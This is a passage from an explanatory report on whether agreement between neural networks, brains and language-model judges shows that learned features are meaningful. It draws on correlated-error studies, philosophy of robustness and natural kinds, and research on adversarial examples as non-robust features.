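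Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these matched the brain much less closely and mostly reflected simple properties such as gradients of brightness. In the late layers of the trained networks, the most shared dimensions grouped photographs by content, such as people, sports, animals and food. When the researchers kept only the five or ten most shared dimensions of each network, its overall similarity to the brain hardly fell, and the average across networks rose slightly. A post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the paper, *universal dimensions of visual representation*, called this some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

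Two other studies support the connection. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* argues that successful networks resemble brains because both have converged on the same representations, and introduces a way to select test materials by how much networks agree on them. Mahner and colleagues found that vision models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted neural activity in macaques and people's judgements of similarity. In their data, how widely a dimension was shared was almost uncorrelated with how much it contributed to the model's similarity structure (0.08), which suggests that the agreement they measured was not simply a result of some features contributing more than others.

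Comparisons between brains and language models are less consistent. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that, on the whole, they support the Platonic hypothesis. Several found that larger models matched brain activity better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained models of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Width can therefore inflate similarity scores between models and brains, as well as between networks.

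A match with the brain is good evidence against artifacts such as traces of image resizing or a habit of one group of annotators, which would not normally shape human vision. The match is much weaker evidence that a dimension does not track the background. The people in the scanner saw the same photographs as the networks, and human brains respond to scenery as well as to animals, so a dimension for open green ground could match the brain too.

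Chen and Bonner point out that if researchers trained a set of networks to count red pixels, that feature would be universal within the set but useless. Their universality score depends on which networks they compare, and most of the networks they used had been trained on similar photographs. In a preliminary analysis of networks trained on different kinds of images, including faces and places, they still found shared dimensions that matched the brain.

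### What a score can reveal about an artifact

If a corrected score is far above chance, the similarity is probably not accidental, but the score does not show what the shared structure represents. Landau and Keren argue that the Platonic hypothesis needs a criterion for determining this, because without one researchers could mistake a spurious correlation for genuine representation. They suggest studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

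A low score does not rule out a shared shortcut either. Cartons are one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If two networks had the same neighbours for every carton picture because of the watermark, and shared no neighbours for any other picture, their overlap would be 0.001. Researchers would probably conclude that the networks had nothing in common, although both had learned the same artifact.

Similarity scores are more informative when the test pictures separate the features in question, as when the researcher swapped the ground under cow 3 and camel 2. Researchers can vary the ground independently of the animal and give the two networks pictures with different ground. If the networks still have similar representations of cows and camels, the ground cannot explain the match.

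## Independence: how much agreement between learners is worth

If two networks still look alike after the corrections for chance, they have probably learned something in common. This similarity is weaker evidence for a claim about the world if such networks would often agree on a shortcut too.

### Agreement in Bayes' rule

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in one network and thinks it equally likely to be meaningful or a shortcut. The researcher then finds the same feature in most other networks. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

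odds after = odds before × P(shared | meaningful) / P(shared | shortcut).

If networks share 95% of meaningful features but only 10% of shortcuts, the ratio is 9.5, and the probability that a shared feature is meaningful rises from 0.50 to 0.90. If they share 90% of shortcuts, the probability rises only to 0.51. In that case the researcher would learn more from a feature the networks did not share, since its probability of being meaningful would fall to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or about 0.33.

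The probability also depends on the starting odds. If only one candidate feature in ten is meaningful, even the favourable ratio of 9.5 raises the probability from 0.10 to just 0.51.

These rates are invented, and the real ones surely vary with the kind of shortcut. Nearly all models can learn the same shortcut if it is easy. All 19 models in the carton experiment recognised more cartons when researchers added a watermark. The hundred runs of BERT all failed on passive sentences, but their results varied widely on some other kinds.

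More networks would help if they were independent. Suppose each network learns a meaningful feature with probability 0.95 and a shortcut with probability 0.5, the prior odds are even, and ten networks all have the feature in question. If each learned it independently, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 613, and the probability that the feature is meaningful is 0.998. If the ten are so alike that either all of them learn a feature or none does, the ratio is 1.9, the same as for a single network, and the probability is 0.66. Partial dependence also limits the ratio. If one shortcut in ten is so easy that every network learns it, the ratio cannot exceed 10, however many networks agree.

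### The effective number of learners

The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula that researchers now use to measure this loss. Suppose n learners make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers then reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging this many independent learners would:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

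Ten learners with ρ = 0 count as ten. With ρ = 0.5 they count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and a hundred such learners count as 1.98. As n grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which here is 2. So one learner of a very different kind can add more than any number of similar ones. This is why a match between a network and a human brain is worth more than a match with another network trained on the same photographs.

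The formula needs the correlation between errors, not between answers, because accurate learners mostly agree anyway.

### Robustness and pseudo-robustness

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in experiments and theories. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring it. He regards robustness as a way to tell the real from the illusory, and an object from "artifacts of perspective". If m derivations fail independently, each with probability p₀, then all of them fail with probability p₀ᵐ. Three independent derivations that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in a thousand times.

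*Seeing Things*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Robert Hudson, states the core argument. Different processes are very unlikely to produce the same artifact independently, so when they produce the same report, the best explanation is that they are reliable and the report is true. Hudson's objection concerns the notion of independence.

Wimsatt knew about this weak point and described a case where it misled a field. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all the models implied that group selection should rarely matter. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. When Wade went back to the models, he found five common assumptions,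 all unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five.

Both supporters and sceptics of group selection built the models, so a shared wish for the result does not explain why the models agreed. Wimsatt attributes the agreement to simplifying habits that the modellers shared. He calls such cases pseudorobustness and warns that good investigators can overlook them for a long time. Agreement between ten network architectures trained on the same photographs could mislead in the same way, because the networks share training data as the modellers shared assumptions.

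Specifying what independence requires is harder. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two kinds. Lines of evidence have ontic independence if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. Probabilistic independence concerns whether the result of one line changes the probability of another. Stegenga and Menon argue that ontic independence is not enough, though many philosophers assume it is. They argue that ontically independent lines of evidence can together support a hypothesis less strongly than individual lines do. A convolutional network and a transformer work differently, but both can learn that a watermark means "carton".

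In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach rejects the usual probabilistic definitions of diversity and offers an explanatory one, on which a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. If the rival explanation is that every network relied on grass, training another network on cows photographed in snow could rule it out, but training another with a new seed would not. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that this account has limits when the methods are theoretical models.

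### How dependent current models are

Language models provide unusually good data on dependence because hundreds of them have answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both got wrong. Unlike kappa, this measure distinguishes between different wrong answers.

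On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, each question has three wrong options, so two models that both got a question wrong would match 33% of the time if they chose at random. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

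Later studies measured ρ directly:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the natural language inference task, with 100 human labels for each sentence pair.
- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Their main panel combined five small open models with two styles of prompt.
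- *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges to check product labels for online shops.
- Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough estimates of unknown quantities, known as Fermi estimation.
- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known.

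| Study | Learners | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges from five small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers, each from a different model | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

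The tasks differ, so the rows are not a ranking. The row for 30 answers is an extrapolation from pairs of models. The last figure also overstates the dependence. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Someone who always forecast 60% and someone who always forecast 40% would have perfectly correlated errors, because only the outcome varies and it is the same for both. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

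Kohli's results include a better comparison with people. Samples of ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, while the nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 across three datasets. The human estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable. Unanimity among the models was also weaker evidence than it appeared. On one dataset, all nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Unanimous answers from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.98% of the time.

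The estimation study shows that a larger group helps little when its members share most of their error on each question. Each model answered each question about 350 times, and typically 91% of the variance in its errors was common to all its answers to the same question. Teams of thirty copies reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the errors had been unbiased on each question. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only about a sixth of the shared error. Debate brought the copies much closer to agreement, reducing the spread of their answers by 93%, but left the shared error almost unchanged.

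An average correlation does not describe the pattern of shared errors either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. They also caution that an effective number of 3.5 does not mean 3.5 judges could replace the panel.

### Does mixing model families help?

The evidence is mixed on whether comparing models from different developers reduces this problem. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's panel the two figures were much closer, at about 0.44 and 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. The frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested were about as correlated across companies as within one.

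In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how much lowering the error correlation between models reduces the false claims they both accept. For 15 open models from five families, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to judge whether a claim was true, then counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared false acceptances rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

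The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both accept the same one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two learners each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of cases. Replacing one with a more independent learner that has the same error rate, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. But if the replacement has an error rate of 24%, both are wrong on 9.2% of cases, and most of the benefit is lost.

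A difference in ability can make models more independent than a difference in developer does. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which was right 93.3% of the time. The small models were more independent partly because they made many mistakes that the others did not, and such mistakes do little to confirm a feature.

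### Why models make the same mistakes

Models sometimes appear to share an error because the answer key is wrong, not because they share a shortcut. *From Small to Large* (2026) audited a set of medical questions that twelve models had answered. On 94 of the questions that all twelve got wrong according to the key, at least eight models had chosen the same answer. The audit rejected the official answer to 59 of these 94. But the auditor was another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which might share the twelve models' errors.

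Wrong keys explain much less in other data. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer, contrary to the key. A model that could search authoritative sources found the key wrong in 23.8% of these cases and right in 65.4%. In the estimation study, removing the 5.5% of questions with doubtful answers changed the models' average shared error by about 5%. Wrong keys could also affect Kim and colleagues' figures, because both leaderboards used MMLU questions, in which *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found a non-negligible share of errors.

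Models may also choose the same wrong option because it is tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper often attributes this to attractive distractors. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Models that also process images behave similarly. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that better models may choose them for that reason.

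The difficulty of the pictures is another possible cause of agreement. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) varied the architecture, the order of the data and many other aspects of networks trained on ImageNet. Kappa was about 0.7 after every change. They then compared 11 very different models and found that 46% of the pictures were "trivial" (virtually every model got them right) and 11.5% were "impossible". When they removed both groups, kappa fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. Label errors contributed only slightly.

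Some of that fall was to be expected, because the researchers had removed the pictures on which the models agreed. Meding and colleagues reply that two models could still have agreed on the rest. A more serious problem here is that whether a picture is "impossible" depends on the networks as much as on the picture. If every network relies on grass to recognize cows, they will all get a cow on a beach wrong, and removing that picture as too difficult would remove the evidence of the shortcut.

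The result therefore depends on how researchers measure difficulty. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Dividing difficulty into finer levels raised this to 13.5%. Hossain and colleagues used the small models' errors, and adjusting for these barely changed the correlation among frontier models. Something other than general difficulty contributes in both cases. On the sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's models missed, "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the wrong answers, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all pairs. This looks like a shared tendency to choose that label, but the figures do not identify the words that trigger it.

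If some models lack a fact, they should fail every question that requires it, so a model should tend to get those questions all right or all wrong. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups of questions in the answers of 24 models to 500 multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall ability, the strongest grouping followed the letter of the correct answer. This grouping depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the grouping followed the letters, not the questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also names option position as a reason models can agree without being right.

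Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model answered it correctly in every arrangement. This left a marginal effect, which disappeared when Ali removed one model from each of two pairs of near-duplicates. In repeated runs of a single model, groups appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of example questions. These results do not rule out shared gaps in knowledge, because in simulations the test usually missed a second ability half as strong as the main one.

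A high error correlation shows that models are far from independent, which weakens the argument from agreement, although it doesn't measure how many shortcuts the models share. If a researcher finds the same feature in nine language models, counting this as nine separate discoveries would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in May 2026, holds that similar learners tend to form similar abstractions when they face similar data and pressures. Unlike the natural abstraction hypothesis, it is mainly about how learning works. On this view, agreement between learners does not show that the world alone fixes the concept.

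Convergent evolution is the model for this. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes, although their ancestors were very different, because they all had to move quickly through water. But the shape also depends on a backbone, which evolved only once and which they all inherited. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water and look nothing like sharks.

One of the strongest pressures on learners is to compress data, as in the gear example. The hypothesis therefore predicts that aliens would probably have arithmetic, geometry and a concept of solid objects. They would share more of our categories if they lived at a similar scale to us, and would learn about chairs, money and promises if they studied human data. An animal that relied on smell might form different abstractions from one that relied on sight.

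An image classifier and a person may agree on ordinary photographs of apples, yet a change that the person can barely see can make the classifier label an apple a toaster. Training the classifier on several resolutions at once brings its concept of an apple much closer to the person's, so learning a human-like concept seems to depend on how the network learns as well as on the photographs.

The proposal's main example of what is at stake is the concept of goodness. Some people think language models such as Claude Opus 3 have learned a general concept of good from human data. If that concept is natural in the strong sense, other capable learners should find it too, and it should remain reliable when an AI system depends on it heavily. If only learners with similar training converge on it, it could match the human concept in nearly every ordinary case and still diverge from it under strong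 optimisation, as in the apple example. The proposal leaves open which of these is true.

Critics object that the contrast between the world and the pressures on learners is unclear, because those pressures are also facts about the world. Wings evolved several times because the laws of physics allow only certain ways to fly, so convergent wings and the laws of flight are parts of the same phenomenon. Another objection is that a less ambitious hypothesis is not automatically more likely.

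The first objection is right about wings, but it does not justify inferring meaning from agreement. Photographers find cows on pasture, and this fact about the world also puts pressure on every network trained on their pictures. But the link between cows and grass holds only where people keep cows on grass, whereas the laws of flight apply to anything with wings. The inference depends on how widely a pressure applies, and agreement between learners that all face the same pressure cannot show this.

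The same goes for goodness. One commenter suggested that intelligent social primates converge on human moral ideas, but that intelligent creatures that live like ants might not. Another replied that this confuses moral instincts with moral concepts, since people who are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic still understand both ideas. Agreement among today's language models does little to settle the matter, because they have learned about goodness from much the same human writing.

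## Meaning: what more a feature needs than predictive success

So far, this report has used "meaningful" loosely, for features that reflect the structure of the world and would hold up beyond one dataset. The grass meets only one of these two requirements. Philosophers have proposed stricter criteria, but each has its own awkward cases.

### Green and grue

One proposal is that a meaningful feature supports correct predictions about new cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to know in advance which features will. Suppose every emerald examined so far was green. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green before some future time t or blue after it. The examined emeralds were therefore also grue, and they fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue after t. Goodman called predicates like "green", which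 we can safely extend to new cases, projectible.

The cow photographs are a milder case of this riddle. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the data support a rule about outlines and a rule about grass equally well. A photograph of a cow on a beach can distinguish those two rules today, whereas no observation before t can distinguish green from grue.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts the main attempts at an answer. Goodman saw that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green". He concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices, perhaps by historical accident. W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped our senses to notice the similarities that helped our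 ancestors survive, so the preference is not an accident. Quine also expected mature sciences to gradually abandon this inherited sense of similarity in favour of whatever features their best theories use.

Neural networks don't have our evolutionary history. Their architecture and training determine which cues they learn easily, so Quine's reassurance does not apply to them.

A feature can also be projectible without representing the thing it predicts. The brightness of the night is a fairly reliable sign of the tides, but a model that had learned only about brightness would not have learned what a tide is.

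### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a criterion based on compression. He imagines sending someone a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits if every dot is sent separately. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars with some exceptions, the sender can describe the bars in a few words and then list the exceptions. By the entropy formula used earlier, the list takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are exceptions and about 730 bits if 25% are. At 50% it takes 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

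Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns we cannot.

By this standard, the link between grass and cows is real. If the ground matches the animal in 95% of pictures, a receiver who can see the ground needs only about 0.29 bits per label instead of 1, although this reduction can disappear when environments are pooled. A pattern can therefore be real in one collection of data and still be a shortcut. Data exhibit many patterns, and the philosopher James McAllister has asked how we can tell whether a particular one is evidence of a phenomenon in the world.

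Dennett also gives the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the socks he has ever lost. It is as precisely defined as the earth's centre of gravity, but it is pointless because, unlike the centre of gravity, it doesn't help anyone describe real forces.

### Causes and purposes

Perhaps a meaningful feature must belong to the causal structure of the world. Hilary Putnam, Ruth Millikan and Richard Boyd all gave natural properties or kinds a central place in their philosophy of science. On Boyd's account, roughly, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some causal mechanism keeps together. For example, common ancestry keeps a cow's hooves, horns and four-chambered stomach together, so someone who recognises a cow in a photograph by its outline can predict much that the photograph does not show. They could predict far less from the category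 "animal standing on grass".

This criterion excludes some useful concepts, such as "weed." Weeds share no biology that sets them apart from other plants, because a weed is just a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. A causal connection isn't enough for reliability either, as the example of pneumonia and coughing showed.

Weeds are the best example in support of a different criterion, that a meaningful feature serves human purposes, but those purposes vary. A grass detector is what someone mapping farmland needs. In the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, knowing the hospital helps anyone who only wants a high overall score, but not a doctor comparing two patients in the same hospital.

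### "Cow", or "cow or grass"?

The remaining criterion is about what a feature stands for. Suppose a unit in a network becomes active for nearly every picture of a cow, and also for an empty green hillside. Its response to the hillside is a mistake if the unit stands for "cow", but correct if it stands for "cow or grass".

Landau and Keren apply this puzzle, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, to neural networks. In their example, a dog normally causes a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light also causes it. A record of the state's causes cannot show whether it represents dogs or only dogs under ideal conditions. Similarity scores likewise cannot show whether two networks' shared response to the hillside is an error.

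According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever its function is to indicate. In the classical version, that function comes from evolution. In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of a person, but one with no evolutionary history. This is a problem for the classical version, which implies that Swampman's thoughts are about nothing. Nicholas Shea accepts this for the first moments, but argues that Swampman's states gain content as he interacts with the world and learns from success and failure. If so, training could give a network's states content too.

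Training does not settle what the unit in the cow example stands for, however. If every cow in the training pictures stood on grass, the unit was useful because it responded to pictures that contained both. Its success in training therefore fits "cow", "grass" and "cow or grass" equally well. Landau and Keren also emphasise what the rest of the system does with a state, which may provide more evidence. For example, if later layers use the unit to answer "pasture" for pictures without animals, that is a reason to think it stands for grass.

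A feature can have determinate content and still be a poor guide to the category it is used to predict. For example, a unit might unambiguously detect Chinese characters across the middle of a picture, but that would be a poor way to recognise cartons.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The criteria are easier to compare on a case where people have no intuitions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Other networks often misclassified such altered pictures too, and often gave the same wrong answer, although researchers had first assumed that these errors were quirks of individual networks.

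*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that adversarial alterations change features that really predict the label. The paper defines a feature f as a function that assigns a number to each input x. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every input.

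Suppose the average of y × f(x) is 0.5 for each of two features. If the worst change lowers the first feature's average by 0.1, the average is still 0.4, so the feature is robust. If the worst change lowers the second feature's average by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class. The second feature is useful but non-robust, and ordinary training does not distinguish it from the first.

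To test whether networks learn such features, the researchers built training sets in which the labels looked wrong:

1. They trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that shifted each class to another, such as "dog" to "frog".
3. They altered the picture very slightly until the network assigned it to the target class.
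4. They gave the altered picture the target class as its label, so people would see an ordinary dog with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
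| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because everything visible in that training set pointed to the wrong class. A network that learned what dogs look like would have called every ordinary dog a frog. The new networks were right far more often than chance because they had learned the invisible patterns instead.

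Different architectures also learn these patterns. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to make a shifted training set, then trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture did on ordinary pictures after this training, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. So the invisible patterns meet the criterion of agreement across architectures, although no person would use them to recognise a dog. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, because a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other cue that predicts equally well.

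### What later work confirmed and disputed

Critics first asked whether the altered pictures contained faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that they did when the target classes were random. A simple classifier that used only robust features scored 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test after training on those pictures. It scored only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the shifted set, so leakage does not explain the more striking result from that set.

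Eric Wallace objected that the new network was only copying the old one, which had in effect supplied the labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, largely accept this description, but reply that the copied features must work on ordinary pictures, or the new network would do badly on them. They give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. If it labels a picture of a horse on a green background "frog", a second network trained on such labels will learn the same association and classify many real frogs correctly. The example supports their point, but it also shows that a cue can work on ordinary pictures and still be a shortcut.

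Another worry, which recalls "grue", is that the sum of a useless, fragile feature and a useful, robust one counts as useful and non-robust under the definitions. Engstrom and colleagues concede this but argue that such mixtures cannot explain their results. The alteration would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the shifted set would associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary pictures.

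In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples exploit only a flaw in one network, not a predictive pattern. They do not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues had never claimed that all adversarial examples were features.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original results and measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. They checked whether an alteration aimed at one network also changed the answers of four others that differed only in their random seeds. When the attacker could make only very small changes, many successful attacks exploited flaws in a single network. With larger changes, most exploited shared patterns. When the researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated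 or recoloured the pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, compared with 4% for those designed not to transfer. This is good evidence that there are two kinds, but the five networks shared their data and architecture, so it doesn't show that the shared patterns matter outside that setting.

The strongest challenge comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built training sets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways. One method used labels. The other three used only pictures and learned by matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. The researchers divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with ordinary pictures, and used the lowest of the four results as the score. On CIFAR-10, robust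 features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. The paper calls non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts".

These results greatly narrow the claim that any learner would find the invisible patterns, but they do not show that the patterns are unreal. A pattern can predict labels even if methods trained without labels ignore it. Li, Wang and colleagues assume that truly useful features should work across many ways of learning, which is close to the argument from agreement. The grass could well pass their test, since learning about grass would help a network fill in hidden patches of pasture.

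### Artefacts of the instrument

Buckner thinks the choice between real patterns and noise is too narrow. The invisible patterns may instead be processing artefacts, systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world, whereas dataset artefacts come from how people collected or labelled the data. Processing artefacts include lens flare and the Doppler effect, which can make a naive listener think that a train's horn changes pitch as it passes. Once people understand the Doppler effect, they can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do.

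His most detailed example comes from mathematics. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal with a sudden jump, but it overshoots at the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. Whether the overshoot counts as an error depends on the purpose. In a recording of a heartbeat, it could help locate the beats, but it would give the wrong voltage to someone calibrating a pacemaker.

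A pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us may look vivid to a bird. Buckner counts those extra colours as real patterns. Networks also detect patterns that people cannot see, and he leaves open which of these are real, like the plumage colours, and which are artefacts, like lens flare. He argues that researchers need a theory of where such patterns come from.

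The criteria disagree about these patterns:

- Prediction: they support correct predictions about new photographs from the same source, but not about pictures that an adversary has altered.
- Compression: on CIFAR-10, an observer starts with 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the label. A classifier that is right 43.7% of the time leaves at most about 2.77 bits. The patterns therefore save at least half a bit per picture, which would eventually repay the cost of describing them, and Dennett would have to call them real.
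- Causes: nobody knows whether they reflect something about dogs and frogs or something about cameras and file formats.
- Purposes: they help someone who only wants to sort ordinary pictures, but not someone who needs a secure system or an explanation that people can follow.
- Content: their content is unclear, because researchers can describe them only by their effects on networks.

### Does the world or the observer choose the abstractions?

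If the way we judge a feature depends on the observer's purposes and senses, the natural abstraction hypothesis may be wrong. Wentworth answers that the physical system mostly determines which information an observer can use. In a box of gas, chaotic collisions soon erase nearly all usable information about the earlier state, except for the energy, the number of particles and the volume. A human, an alien or a machine trying to predict the gas's later state would have only these quantities to use.

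The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds converge on the same concepts almost entirely because the minds are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and a system with unlimited memory needs no abstractions because it can store a separate rule for every situation. To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a game in which players flip pixels between black and white on a 6 by 6 grid. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while the other scores for black pixels in the central square and white ones around the rim. If both must use short programs, the first will probably develop the concept "top half" and the second "central square", although they see the same grid with the same senses. The essay concludes that if the convergence hypothesis holds only for minds with similar senses,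 surroundings, constraints and goals, it is close to trivial.

A defender replied that senses matter less as minds become more capable. People cannot see infrared light, but they discovered it and found it useful. On this view, each environment offers a distinct set of natural abstractions, and weaker minds use different parts of it. A mind can avoid natural abstractions, but only they allow it to reason correctly with little computation. Simulating every detail is correct but takes a great deal of computation, while using a bad abstraction takes little but gives wrong answers. The defender also accepted that the hypothesis would be false if highly capable, general-purpose minds with different goals did not converge.

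The pixel game is a weak counterexample because its starting grid is random and has no structure of its own to summarise, so the categories can come only from the scoring rules. A gas does have such structure, but physicists still have to decide which microscopic states to treat as the same, and critics of universality argue that different observers could decide differently. A reasonable middle position is that the observer chooses what to predict and in how much detail, and the physical system then determines which summaries will work.

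Current networks cannot settle this dispute. Critics point out that these networks all learn from things people made at human scale, such as photographs, text and code. Satellite images and medical scans broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments and chose where to point them. Networks trained on such data would probably learn similar abstractions whether the world or the observer determined them. Most image classifiers are also narrow, so even defenders of the hypothesis would expect them to use only some of the natural abstractions.

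### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement arises because "is it meaningful?" combines three questions: whether the pattern is real, whether its link to the task is stable wherever the model has to work, and whether the pattern is the concept people intended. Dennett's criterion addresses the first question. Projectibility and causes bear mainly on the second, and purposes and content on the third.

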